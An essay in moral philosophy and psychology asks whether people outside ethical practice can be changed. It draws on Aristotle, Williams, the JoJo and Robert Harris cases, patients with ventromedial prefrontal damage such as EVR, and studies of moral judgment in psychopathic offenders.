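But in Book 7 he says that intemperate people in general lack regret, not only the worst of them. Solis himself says Aristotle seems not to have noticed the contradiction. A simpler explanation is that Aristotle uses "bad people" more loosely in Book 9, to include people without self-control. In one translation, he gives people without self-control as an example of people at odds with themselves, though in Solis's translation he says only that bad people are like those without self-control.

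Whichever reading is right, calling a living person incurable is risky. Connor behaves exactly like Igor, and anyone who saw only their behaviour would give up on both. Solis allows that even Igor might change after some catastrophe, because Aristotle's claims about conduct hold only for the most part.

### An answer the bad man cannot use

According to Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Plato wanted to show every person that he had good reason to be just, however clever or powerful he was. Aristotle also presents his *Ethics* as practical advice about how to live. But if character comes from habituation, the advice arrives too late. By the time someone is old enough to reason well about his whole life, he has long since become good or bad, and he will reason from the desires he already has. (Williams notes that something other than reasoning might still change him.)

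Aristotle nevertheless thinks that a virtuous life would be better for the badly brought-up man himself, not just for his neighbours. Williams concludes that Aristotle's answer "cannot be given *to* each person" but is still an answer *for* each person, meaning that it applies even to people who can't understand it.

It is hard to show that this man really is ill. He may say he is perfectly content, and Williams thinks a few horrible people actually are. If someone reformed him and he was grateful, that wouldn't prove he had been ill, since people brainwashed by a sect are grateful too. Williams compares this with the case of Susan, a suicidal teenager who cannot believe her life will improve. Her friends can say they acted in her real interest by keeping her alive, because her despair was a general incapacity that prevented her from seeing what was good for her, and it later lifted. The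 sect can't point to any such incapacity in its recruits.

Aristotle would need to show that bad upbringing leaves a similar incapacity. He believed people have an inner drive towards a life of at least ordinary civic virtue, but Williams complains that Aristotle doesn't say enough about how a poor upbringing blocks it. Williams adds that knowing someone's real interests does not by itself give anyone the right to impose them on him. It may be in Robinson's interest to stop drinking, but it doesn't follow that his doctor or the state may make him stop. Anyone who wants to punish bad people for their own good would have to deal with both problems.

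### JoJo and Robert Harris

Two philosophical cases published in 1987 show that "badly brought up" can mean quite different things. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. His father gives him a special education and lets him watch him at work. JoJo admires his father and grows up to share his values. As an adult he has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers that he does.

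Gary Watson, in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*, discusses the murderer Robert Harris. In 1978 Harris and his brother took a car from two sixteen-year-old boys in San Diego to use in a bank robbery. Harris shot both boys, and soon afterwards ate the rest of their hamburgers and laughed at his brother for feeling sick. He had already been in prison for killing a man. The newspaper report that Watson quotes also describes Harris's childhood. His father was violent, and his mother blamed the boy for her troubles and pushed him away when he tried to touch her. His sister remembered him as a sensitive child who cried at *Bambi*. At fourteen he went to a youth prison for stealing a car, and she said other inmates raped him there. After his release he tortured animals and laughed about it.

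JoJo's ability to learn may be intact, even though he learned the wrong things. He loved his father, copied him, and came to enjoy what his father enjoyed, which is roughly how Burnyeat thinks people become good. He may well be capable of shame too, but he would feel it if his father caught him showing mercy. So pleasure and shame lead people towards ethics only if someone has taught them to enjoy and be ashamed of the right things. Aristotle would presumably call JoJo incurable, since he has no regrets. Punishing him would probably confirm his father's lesson that the strong hurt the weak.

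Harris's case looks more like damage. His father's violence was an example to him, but nobody seems to have brought him up to admire cruelty, as JoJo's father brought up JoJo. Watson sees Harris's malice as an intelligible response to the way people had treated him, and thinks that others might have become as vile in his place. If his sister's memory is accurate, Harris was once able to feel for others, so he lost something that JoJo may never have had the chance to develop. He also seems to have known what other people thought of his life. While awaiting execution, he told his sister that he had had his chance and had taken the road to hell. That may have been bravado, but JoJo would not describe his own life that way.

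Harris had also been punished a great deal, by his parents and then in prison, and it hadn't taught him to care about anyone. His case alone can't show that punishment made him worse. The damage may have been physical as well as emotional, because before his execution in 1992 his lawyers argued that his mother's drinking during pregnancy had injured his brain.

Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible for his actions, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that they are wrong. Watson is more torn about Harris, whom he regards as both a victim and a man who wholeheartedly embraces evil. But deciding how much blame either man deserves would not settle what might change him.

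The two kinds of bad upbringing can overlap. JoJo spent his boyhood afternoons in a torture chamber and may have lost the ability to pity anyone, in which case he would be damaged as well. One test is whether he treats anyone well for that person's own sake. If he would sit up with his sick father, he already takes one man's need as a reason to act, and someone he came to admire might teach him that the prisoners have needs too. Harris would first have needed someone he could trust, which would have been far easier to provide when he was six.

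## Patient EVR and two people brain-injured as infants

Nobody could say how much of Robert Harris's cruelty came from a damaged brain. Neurologists know more about some other patients, because they can see the damage on a scan and know roughly when it happened. Some of these patients were injured after they had learned right from wrong, and others when they were babies.

The damage is in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead and near the midline. *The prefrontal cortex* reports that people with damage there may have blunted or unstable emotions, lose empathy, behave tactlessly, and fail to weigh the future consequences of their actions. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), reviewing decades of research, add that such patients have trouble recognising emotions and imagining the future.

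### EVR after his operation

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known of these patients, EVR, in 1985. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him as a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. Surgeons then removed a large tumour from under his frontal lobes, which left him with damage to the lower and inner parts of both lobes.

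His intelligence and memory were still above average, and he had been a successful accountant. But *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he then drifted from job to job, divorced twice in two years, and went bankrupt after joining a risky business with a disreputable partner. He could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant.

None of this is especially wicked. Greene and Haidt (2002) note that patients like EVR are more likely to hurt themselves than to hurt other people. EVR's family presumably suffered too, but his problem extends well beyond morality, since he also can't choose a restaurant.

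### The tests he passed

Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991) tested whether EVR had forgotten how people ought to behave. They asked him how to settle everyday disagreements, what would happen if someone broke a social rule, and how a person might reach a social goal, such as making friends. They also gave him Kohlberg's dilemma about the man whose wife is dying. EVR did as well as healthy people or better.

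Damasio calls this patient Elliot in *Descartes' Error*. He recalls that Elliot, after listing plenty of sensible things a person could do in some situation, remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. On the tests, Elliot had to come up with possibilities, which he did well, but he didn't have to pick one and live with it.

Damasio and colleagues (1990) also showed EVR and a few similar patients pictures, some of them disturbing, and measured how much their skin sweated. Healthy people sweat slightly more when they see something like a mutilated body. The patients barely responded, although they reacted normally to a sudden loud noise. One patient said he knew the pictures should disturb him, but they didn't. The patients responded more when asked to talk about what they saw, so the feeling may still be there but be harder to trigger.

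### A card game with delayed losses

Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1994) invented a card game that resembles EVR's troubles with money. The player takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card from two of the decks wins $100 in play money, and every card from the other two wins $50. Some cards also bring a loss. For every ten cards, the losses total $1,250 in the $100 decks, leaving the player $250 worse off, and $250 in the $50 decks, leaving him $250 better off.

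The player doesn't know this at first. Healthy people gradually move to the $50 decks, and after a while they begin to sweat slightly before taking a card from a $100 deck. Patients with ventromedial damage keep going back to the $100 decks and don't sweat beforehand. The usual interpretation is that a loss doesn't leave them with a bad feeling that would warn them the next time.

This may make them sound less teachable than they are. In the original game, the bad decks look good early on because the big losses come later. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the bad decks cost players money from the start, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. Perhaps they can learn from an early and obvious penalty, and have trouble mainly with giving up something that has already rewarded them, as a lot of bad conduct does at first.

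### Two children from good homes

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two young adults whose brains had been damaged before they were 16 months old.

The woman, by then 20, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, and nobody noticed anything odd until she was three, when scolding and physical punishment had little effect on her. By 14 she needed residential treatment. She stole from her family and other children, lied constantly, attacked people, and was arrested several times for shoplifting. She became pregnant at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. Her teachers thought she was intelligent. She never expressed guilt, and she blamed other people for her troubles.

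The man was 23. Surgeons had removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. At school he was unmotivated and occasionally had outbursts of anger, but he wasn't especially disruptive, and he graduated from high school. His behaviour then got much worse. He lived in filth, ran up large debts, committed badly planned thefts and sometimes assaulted people. He fathered a child and did nothing for the child.

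Both grew up in stable middle-class homes with parents who gave them a great deal of time, and their siblings turned out well. They had the care that Victor and the Bucharest children lacked, but their moral development was still impaired.

Their general intelligence was normal, like EVR's, but they did badly on the kinds of problems he had solved easily. They thought of few ways to settle a dispute and took little account of how other people would feel. On Kohlberg's dilemmas they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. This is strange in the woman's case, because punishment had never much affected her behavior.

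They also did badly at the card game, and like the adult patients they didn't sweat before taking a risky card. A loud noise made them sweat normally, so their bodies could respond to something unpleasant, but they didn't learn to respond in advance.

Anderson and colleagues had studied more than 25 people who suffered prefrontal damage as adults, and those patients generally did not steal or attack people. The researchers suggested that EVR kept the moral knowledge he had acquired as a boy but could no longer use it properly, while the two people injured as infants never acquired it. These two looked rather like people with psychopathy, which is not an acquired injury, except that their aggression was impulsive and their lies were childishly easy to see through.

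Two people are very few to build a theory on, and their injuries differed. The woman's damage was on both sides of the brain and included the ventromedial region, while the man's was only on the right side and spread well beyond that region. Reports from 1947 and 1990 describe similar lifelong trouble after early frontal injuries, but they don't locate the damage precisely.

### Does it matter when the injury happened?

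In *Arrested development*, Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) tested more people with early injuries, though such patients are rare, so any group of them is small. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014), the participants read 50 short scenarios and answered a yes-or-no question about what they would do. In some, they could gain by breaking a moral rule, for example by harming an annoying boss.

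People with early ventromedial damage accepted these selfish acts more often than people with early damage elsewhere in the brain. Those injured before age five accepted the most, followed by those injured during their school years. People injured between the ages of 30 and 60 rejected nearly all of the acts, as healthy people do.

However, the early group usually approved of lying to save other people from physical harm, about as often as the other groups did. The researchers concluded that these patients appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight when it competes with their own. Itard said something similar about Victor, who liked being useful as long as he didn't have to give anything up. Answers about imaginary situations are only weak evidence of how people act, but these are consistent with how the two Iowa patients lived.

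Children often recover well from early brain injuries. Some lose the whole left half of the cortex in infancy and still grow up with milder language problems than one would expect. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is different because distant parts of the brain may need to interact with it to develop normally. Someone injured later can also use what he learned while the region still worked.

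The effects of early and late injuries can't be cleanly separated, however. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes a man who was nine when an iron bar at a sawmill sprang back and broke his skull. He had been well-mannered and an excellent student, but after the injury he became disobedient and quarrelsome. At 40 he had a job as a civil servant, but he punched his teenage son in front of the boy's friends for very little reason, and afterwards thought about killing himself. He also attacked friends, and avoided apologising in case they told him off and he lost his temper again. He seems to mind what he does but be unable to stop, which is the third of the four ways of being outside ethical practice.

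*Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* describes another child, GC, an eight-year-old who had damage to nearly all of both frontal lobes but whose social and emotional abilities were considerably preserved. The Iowa man caused only mild concern at that age, though, so GC may still develop difficulties.

### Brain damage and crime

Cases like these don't prove that frontal lobe damage makes someone a criminal, though people sometimes treat them as proof. *Neurobiological Correlates in Forensic Assessment* reports that head injuries are more common among offenders than in the general population, but that nobody can yet predict whether a person with prefrontal damage will offend. Some people with the same injuries as offenders commit no crimes.

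Ryan Darby and colleagues (2018) collected 17 cases of people who began to commit crimes after a brain lesion. The lesions were in different places, some outside the prefrontal cortex, but all were in areas connected to the same network. Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues (2025) looked at the white matter in 17 such cases and found that criminal behaviour was most closely linked to damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that joins the frontal and temporal lobes. This suggests that the connections matter as much as any single region. But the researchers chose these people because they had committed crimes, so we can't tell from these cases how often such damage leads to crime.

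### Roskies's walking counterexamples

In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies argues that patients like EVR disprove motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation.

Roskies presents internalists with a dilemma, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They can claim only that moral judgments motivate practically rational people. But if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, this is true by definition and applies to judgments about anything, not only morality. Or they can claim that a moral belief motivates everyone who holds it, because of its content. This isn't true by definition, and Roskies thinks the patients refute it. They use moral words correctly and make the same judgments as other people, but they don't act on them, and their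 skin doesn't respond to emotionally charged pictures. She takes the missing skin response as evidence that they have no motivation.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that the patients may lack moral concepts, may use words like "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong, or may be motivated after all. The first reply fits the Iowa pair much better than EVR, who had an ordinary childhood and passed the tests.

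The suggestion that the patients are motivated is harder to dismiss. Internalists need only a little motivation, which other things can outweigh. People injured as adults rarely steal or attack anyone, perhaps because their moral judgments still move them, though it could also be habit. A man who doesn't sweat at a picture of a mutilated body may still be somewhat inclined to keep a promise. EVR was indecisive about restaurants even though he presumably wanted dinner, which also counts against Roskies.

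### Whether the patients believe what they say

Michael Cholbi accepted that the patients understand moral concepts and aren't just repeating other people's opinions, but he doubted that they hold the moral beliefs they express. Someone can reason that if slavery is wrong then selling people is wrong, without believing that slavery is wrong.

Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that such a person could not say whether selling people is wrong, because that requires a view about slavery itself. But the patients give the same answers as everyone else.

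Cholbi also argued that someone who believes something will normally behave as if they believe it, and that the patients don't. Roskies replies that if "normally" allows for exceptions, the patients may be among them, and that if it doesn't, Cholbi has assumed the internalism he set out to defend.

Cholbi's most unusual argument was that the patients are bad at working out what other people believe, and so can't be trusted about their own beliefs. Roskies points out that the test he cited was about faux pas, which requires a person to tell how a remark will make someone feel. The same patients performed normally on standard tests of whether they understand that someone can have a false belief. A person also doesn't need to be able to attribute a belief to others before he can attribute it to himself. Fermat, for example, knew he believed his last theorem when he had no reason to think anyone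 else did.

Her own explanation is that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them. She compares this to damage to the hippocampus, after which patients can't form new memories of facts and events but still have old ones. In her view, this region also connects moral thoughts to emotion and motivation, and an injury breaks the connection. If the connection depends only on how the brain is wired, it isn't a necessary one.

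I think Roskies's argument is stronger than Cholbi's, but it still depends on the patients having no motivation at all.

 She later acknowledged that the evidence was inconclusive, because nobody had yet run the best tests of how these patients think and behave.

Newer evidence also suggests that their judgments are not quite normal. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients on dilemmas in which a person can save several people by doing something horrible to one. The patients approved of the horrible act unusually often, although they judged other kinds of dilemmas normally. Young (2010) found that patients with this damage also had trouble judging harmful intentions, and were more lenient than other people toward someone who tries to hurt a person and fails.

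*Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths (2017)* argues that the patients form weaker judgments about what they ought to do, and so are less strongly moved to act. That would let internalists explain the behaviour while keeping the link between judgment and motivation. But the explanation needs a way to measure a judgment's strength that doesn't depend on how far the person acts on it.

In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Bromwich questions whether using moral words correctly proves that someone understands them. She borrows an example from Tyler Burge about a man who can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but thinks they are works of art or religious objects and not really for sitting on. He uses the word correctly without understanding what a sofa is. The example works, but the man's misunderstanding shows as soon as he starts explaining sofas. EVR could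 explain social and moral problems perfectly well, so an internalist would still have to say what EVR had failed to understand.

If Roskies is right, EVR has moral concepts but isn't moved by them, so he is outside ethical practice in the second way. If his moral judgments still move him a little, he is closer to the man from the sawmill.

### When penalties don't teach

Reader proposes using rewards and penalties to make an outsider conform until he sees the point. This assumes that he can learn from them. EVR could already explain the point of most social rules, so his difficulty comes when he has to choose. The threat of bankruptcy did not keep him out of a bad business, because the profits looked close and the losses far away. A bank account that required a relative's signature would probably have helped him more.

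The Iowa woman is a harder case. She didn't respond to punishment at three, when it presumably came soon after she misbehaved. Later, staff at her treatment centres tried contingency management, which attaches rewards and penalties to particular behaviour, but neither that nor medication helped. There is no reason to expect harsher penalties would have worked better, and they would have hurt her without helping her.

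Anderson and colleagues suspected that her injury had damaged the brain's control over reward and punishment, and with it her ability to learn anything people normally learn that way. They suggested, but had not tested, that a different balance of rewards and punishments, perhaps combined with drugs that act on serotonin or dopamine, might allow other parts of the brain to take over. Both patients kept choosing the cards that paid $100 at once, which may make rewards look more promising than penalties, but if a reward works only when it is immediate, someone has to keep supplying it every time.

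The man did better for a while, getting through high school without causing much trouble. Anderson and colleagues thought he might have got worse afterwards because he had lost the structure of the school day. If so, the timetable and the teachers had kept his behaviour under control without teaching him to manage alone. Reader would say that he had never got past conforming. A few more years of conforming would still have benefited the people he later threatened and stole from.

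## What prisoners with psychopathy understand about right and wrong

Clinicians diagnose psychopathy from an interview and a person's records. They cannot diagnose it from a scan, although a scan did show doctors what EVR had lost. They have studied psychopathy mostly in men in prison or secure hospitals.

Some of these men talk about morality with great confidence. In *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, Wonderly retells an interview in which a man described how he had kidnapped, raped and killed a woman. He then told the interviewer that the secret of a good relationship was caring, communication and compassion, and that he tried to practise all three. He may have been lying or showing off, or he may not have seen anything odd about his advice.

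### A score out of forty

Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with psychologist Robert Hare's revised Psychopathy Checklist. They give the person 0, 1 or 2 points for each of twenty characteristics, such as superficial charm, callousness, impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals. A total of 30 is enough for a diagnosis, and the average person scores about 4. According to Wonderly, psychopaths make up less than one per cent of the population, and the vast majority are men.

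The cutoff score of 30 is a convention. Some European researchers use 26 instead, so the same man could count as a psychopath in a Dutch study but not in an American one.

Critics doubt that everyone who reaches 30 has the same condition. Two men can each reach that score by getting full marks on fifteen items and nothing on the other five, yet share only ten characteristics. Researchers usually divide the items into two groups, one about coldness and manipulation and the other about an impulsive, antisocial way of life, and many now divide them further into four facets. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that these facets were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways, and suggests this is why earlier studies disagreed. If so, two men with the same total could answer moral questions differently, and a study that compared only totals might find no link between psychopathy and moral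 decisions.

A claim like "psychopaths know right from wrong" may be true of some psychopaths and false of others. Such variation wouldn't prove that psychopathy is several conditions, since one illness can have symptoms with different effects.

Another problem is that the items include callousness, lack of remorse and criminal behaviour, so we learn nothing new from finding that high scorers are callous men with criminal records. A clinician who gives a man a high score has already judged that other people's suffering doesn't trouble him much, but she has not tested what he understands.

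### Hitting a child and talking in class

In 1995, the British psychologist James Blair tested psychopathic inmates' understanding of right and wrong with the moral/conventional task that Turiel and his colleagues had used with children.

*Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) lists the eight school stories Blair used. In four, a child hits another child, knocks one over, takes someone's bag or smashes the school piano. In the other four, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the classroom without permission, and another turns his back on the teacher. After each story, the participant answers the usual questions, including why the act is bad and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it.

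Blair's psychopathic inmates did not separate the two kinds of story, as small children do. They tended to say that all the acts would be unacceptable, whatever the teacher said. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining their answers. Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that the sample was small.

Blair thought that most people find it unpleasant to see someone in distress, and so learn to avoid causing it. Someone who lacks this reaction would have no special reason to object to hitting, and would treat the ban on it like any other rule. He should therefore say that the teacher could lift it, just as she could lift the ban on talking. Blair's inmates made the opposite mistake and said that she could lift neither ban.

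A likely reason is that the prisoners wanted to look good. A man who hopes to convince a psychologist that he has reformed has nothing to gain by saying that some rules don't matter. He may know that talking in class is different from hitting and still condemn both.

The wish to look good doesn't explain so easily why these men said less about victims. Saying "It would hurt him" is an easy way for an inmate to reassure people, so a man who leaves it out may not have thought of it. This is the more interesting part of Blair's result, but it needs support from larger studies.

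Dolan and Fullam gave the same stories to 115 boys in secure care or young offender institutions in north-west England, who were 16 on average. Under the ordinary rules, boys with high, medium and low psychopathy scores told the two kinds of act apart equally well. When the teacher in the story permitted the acts, the high scorers distinguished them less than the medium scorers did. They were also more lenient about both kinds of act than the low scorers, whereas Blair's adults had been unusually strict.

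It is hard to see why the same lack of feeling would make men forbid everything and boys allow more. SPSP's *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?* discusses a similar difference, in which juvenile offenders show a broader range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults. It suggests that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may get better at presenting themselves well, which would fit the suspicion about Blair's inmates.

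### Taking away the reason to exaggerate

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task. The prisoners had to sort the acts into moral and conventional wrongs, so they could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything.

The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but their IQs and their scores on some facets of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong, which is a more cautious claim than that they do know.

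The new format also has a weakness, because a man can sort the acts correctly by remembering which ones upset other people, without thinking that any of them is wrong. Blair's question about why an act was bad revealed more about whether inmates thought it was wrong, even though they could exaggerate their answers to his other questions.

### Fourteen men and a runaway trolley

Other researchers have used dilemmas in which harming one person saves several others. In the best known, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. In another version, a switch can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. Most people are more willing to use the switch than to push the man.

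Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders there and 35 men with no convictions. In a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol had risen significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. But all three groups answered the dilemmas similarly, with no statistically significant differences between them. They were more willing to cause harm at a distance than through physical contact. The psychopathic offenders also did about as well as the others on a questionnaire about matters such as keeping promises and not stealing.

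The title claims more than the experiment can support. With only 14 psychopathic men, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. These men were 20 to 40 per cent more willing to cause harm in four of the eleven dilemmas where it would benefit other people, which could be chance or a real difference. The researchers also asked "Would you do it?" rather than whether it was wrong. And philosophers disagree about the footbridge dilemma, so giving the same answer as most people doesn't show that a man knows the right one.

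The wording of the question may matter. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes 102 students who considered ten dilemmas and answered both whether they would sacrifice someone and whether doing so was acceptable. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This is the best evidence that people can keep the usual standards but care less about following them, though it comes from a student questionnaire and not from prisoners.

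*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used sacrificial dilemmas, and others used tests based on Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so differences in psychopathy account for about two per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning, and the second figure was not statistically significant. The average was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so 0.14 may be too high.

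This is strong evidence against the popular idea that psychopaths are blind to morality, but it is weaker evidence about prisoners. Only seven of the samples, with fewer than 400 people in total, came from forensic settings. Most of the others were made up of students or members of the public who had filled in a questionnaire about their own personalities. The forensic results also varied widely, with a correlation of 0.02 for Cima and colleagues and 0.33 for a study of 48 prisoners by Michael Koenigs and colleagues. The analysis included no studies of the moral/conventional task. For dilemmas, it treated a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of a moral deficit, a measure that would also classify a sincere utilitarian as morally deficient.

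Marshall and colleagues found a somewhat clearer pattern in studies that asked people which considerations matter to them when judging whether something is wrong. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17). They also gave less weight to authority and purity, so the pattern extends beyond concern for victims. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) had asked 222 male offenders such questions in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, and also found that psychopathy was associated with less concern about harm and fairness.

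A person might give unusual answers because he misjudges what society disapproves of, or because his own standards are different. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on dilemmas, describes an American online study that tried to separate these explanations. Some participants judged whether an act was acceptable to them, and others judged whether society would find it acceptable. If people with psychopathic traits only misread society, their answers should have been equally unusual in both groups. The results suggested that both explanations were partly right, so what looks like indifference may involve some misunderstanding.

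### Three ways to read the evidence

Cima and colleagues think that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care. This is the second of the four ways of being outside ethical practice, having the concepts without being moved by them. The normal results on dilemmas and the forced-choice task support this reading, as do the answers of the students who called an act unacceptable but said they would do it. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that researchers have taken such findings to reflect a "puzzling dissociation" between normal moral knowledge and immoral behaviour.

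Many of these men also look after themselves badly, which indifference to other people alone would not explain. Wonderly repeats Hare's story of a man who stopped to buy beer on his way to a party and found he had forgotten his wallet. Not wanting to walk back for it, he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed a petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. He seems to have given little thought to his own future or the attendant's. Jeanette Kennett argues that such people can barely pursue a goal for long, which makes them poor examples of the rational, strong-willed amoralist that philosophers discuss. Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti reply that psychopaths may overlook information about how to get what they want but can still reason properly from what they notice.

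Other philosophers think that psychopaths use moral words without grasping them. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, discusses Dan, a successful media personality and friend of the psychologist Elton McNeil. Dan could talk like a caring person. But he had noticed that he felt nothing at the funeral of his best friend from school, and had decided that night that he wouldn't miss his parents either.

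Denham compares moral understanding to seeing what a picture shows. A man who couldn't see pictures as pictures might use a very long rule book that lists which arrangements of lines represent a tree or a bowl of fruit. He would often give the right answer but never see the tree. She thinks that judging an act cruel in the ordinary way means responding to it as cruel, which a rule book can't teach.

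This comparison explains how someone could pass a test without understanding what it tests. It also helps explain the man who recommended compassion and the inmates who said less about victims. But the odd remarks in this literature are anecdotes that clinicians chose because they were striking, and other violent criminals say self-serving things too. A man with a rule book should also struggle with pictures unlike those in the book. Few people have had to decide whether to push a stranger off a footbridge, yet the Dutch offenders gave the usual answers. So if psychopaths rely on rules, those rules must be flexible enough to cover unfamiliar cases.

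A third reading is that psychopaths grasp moral rules but lack the concept of a person who can be wronged. Levy argues that only persons can suffer a certain kind of harm, and that nobody can intend it without understanding what a person is and why persons matter. A person has a past and plans for the future. Levy thinks that psychopaths have trouble imagining themselves at other times, and so don't fully understand what they take away when they ruin somebody's life. This would also explain why the man with the piece of wood took so little care of his own future.

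Blair's finding about victims fits this reading, and so does the low weight that people with psychopathic traits give to harm. One rapist with a high psychopathy score said he didn't really understand why his victims were frightened, because he had been scared himself and had not found it unpleasant. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual moral dilemmas can't detect this sort of problem, because they test abstract principles and people can answer them from verbal knowledge. When the researchers asked members of the public separately about frightening people and injuring them, psychopathic traits did affect the answers.

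But a swindler has to know a lot about people. He has to work out that a widow is saving for her grandson's education, and how she will feel if he offers to double the money. It is hard to believe he doesn't know she has a future. Denham describes the psychopath as someone who often knows other people's purposes but doesn't usually treat them as reasons for him to act. If Levy's psychopath has the same deficit, the third reading is close to the first, because a man who doesn't see why the widow's plans matter may be one who doesn't care about them.

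On the whole, the evidence suggests that most prisoners with psychopathy know which acts other people count as wrong, but many have a weaker grasp of what is bad about those acts for the victim. Their understanding is incomplete, though much greater than an infant's.

### What counts as a moral judgment

We would learn more about what psychopaths know from larger and better experiments, but these may not settle the dispute between internalists and externalists over whether a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation.

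Suppose a psychopathic prisoner passed every possible test of moral understanding but remained completely unmoved. An externalist would count his answers as moral judgments, but an internalist would not, because real moral judgments would have moved him. If he failed the tests, the internalist would say that this was to be expected. But Roskies, replying to Kennett and Cordelia Fine, argues that even if psychopaths' concepts are impaired, they are plausibly still moral concepts. She also doubts that people must be able to tell moral from conventional wrongs to make a moral judgment.

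Each side can accept either result because it has already decided what counts as a moral judgment. Wonderly thinks that much of the debate depends on whether the two sides can agree on a test for moral judgment that doesn't assume anything about motivation. Some philosophers have proposed the moral/conventional task or skill in using moral concepts as the test, but others dispute both.

This objection seems right about the word "judgment", but it doesn't make the experiments pointless. Whatever philosophers call a prisoner's answers, researchers can still find out whether he notices that someone is frightened, thinks of the victim unprompted, and is slightly reluctant to hurt her. The label matters even less for Reader's purposes, because internalists and externalists agree that a man who is completely unmoved doesn't treat another person's need as a reason to act.

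### Kennett's comparison with autism

Many philosophers think the deficit in psychopathy is emotional. Jesse Prinz calls psychopathy "the perfect test case" for his view that people need emotions to become moral. On this view, psychopaths can't share other people's distress or feel guilty, so they can't make moral judgments at all. It belongs to a tradition going back to David Hume, who thought morality depends on sympathy.

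Kennett (2002), in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, argues that weak empathy is not enough to put someone outside morality. Autistic people often find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, yet they don't share psychopaths' indifference. Kennett draws on accounts by autistic adults who care a great deal about treating others properly. Where other people rely on intuition, they may have to work out explicitly what to do, by asking questions and looking for rules they can apply consistently.

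Kennett's explanation comes from Kant. She thinks moral agents must care about finding out what they have reason to do and about acting on it, and that autistic people can have this concern even when they can't easily imagine how somebody feels. Wonderly reports that, on Kennett's view, psychopaths lack this concern, or reverence for reason. Kennett doesn't deny that this reverence involves feeling, since Kant thought people need a kind of moral feeling to be receptive to reason, but it is different from sharing another person's pain.

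Kennett's comparison of autistic people with psychopaths would be more convincing if both groups lacked the same kind of empathy. "Empathy" can mean working out what someone feels or being affected by it. Blair has argued that autism and psychopathy involve different problems. Autistic people tend to have trouble working out what others feel, but may be very upset once they learn that somebody is suffering. Psychopaths are often good enough at working out what people feel to manipulate them, but aren't affected by those feelings. So Kennett shows that someone can be bad at reading other people and still be moral, but not that someone could be moral if other people's suffering never affected him.

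It isn't clear that reason moves the people she describes, either. Victoria McGeer has suggested that some autistic people's moral concern comes from a strong desire for order, which is a feeling too. Autistic people also vary widely, and those who write about their lives may not be typical.

Still, the comparison helps to decide who is outside ethical practice. Suppose a woman returns to work the day after her mother's death. One colleague doesn't notice her grief and asks her about a late report. When somebody tells him about the death, he is horrified and asks what he ought to do for her. Another colleague sees her grief at once, says all the right things, and borrows money from her while she is too distracted to refuse. The first treats her need as a reason as soon as he knows about it, so by Reader's account he is inside ethical practice, though clumsy at it. The second understands her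 feelings better, but this makes no difference to how he treats her.

Weak empathy alone therefore doesn't put a person outside ethical practice, at least when it means difficulty recognising what others feel. It makes ethics harder to learn, because he depends on others to tell him what he has missed, but he can ask them and will usually want to know.

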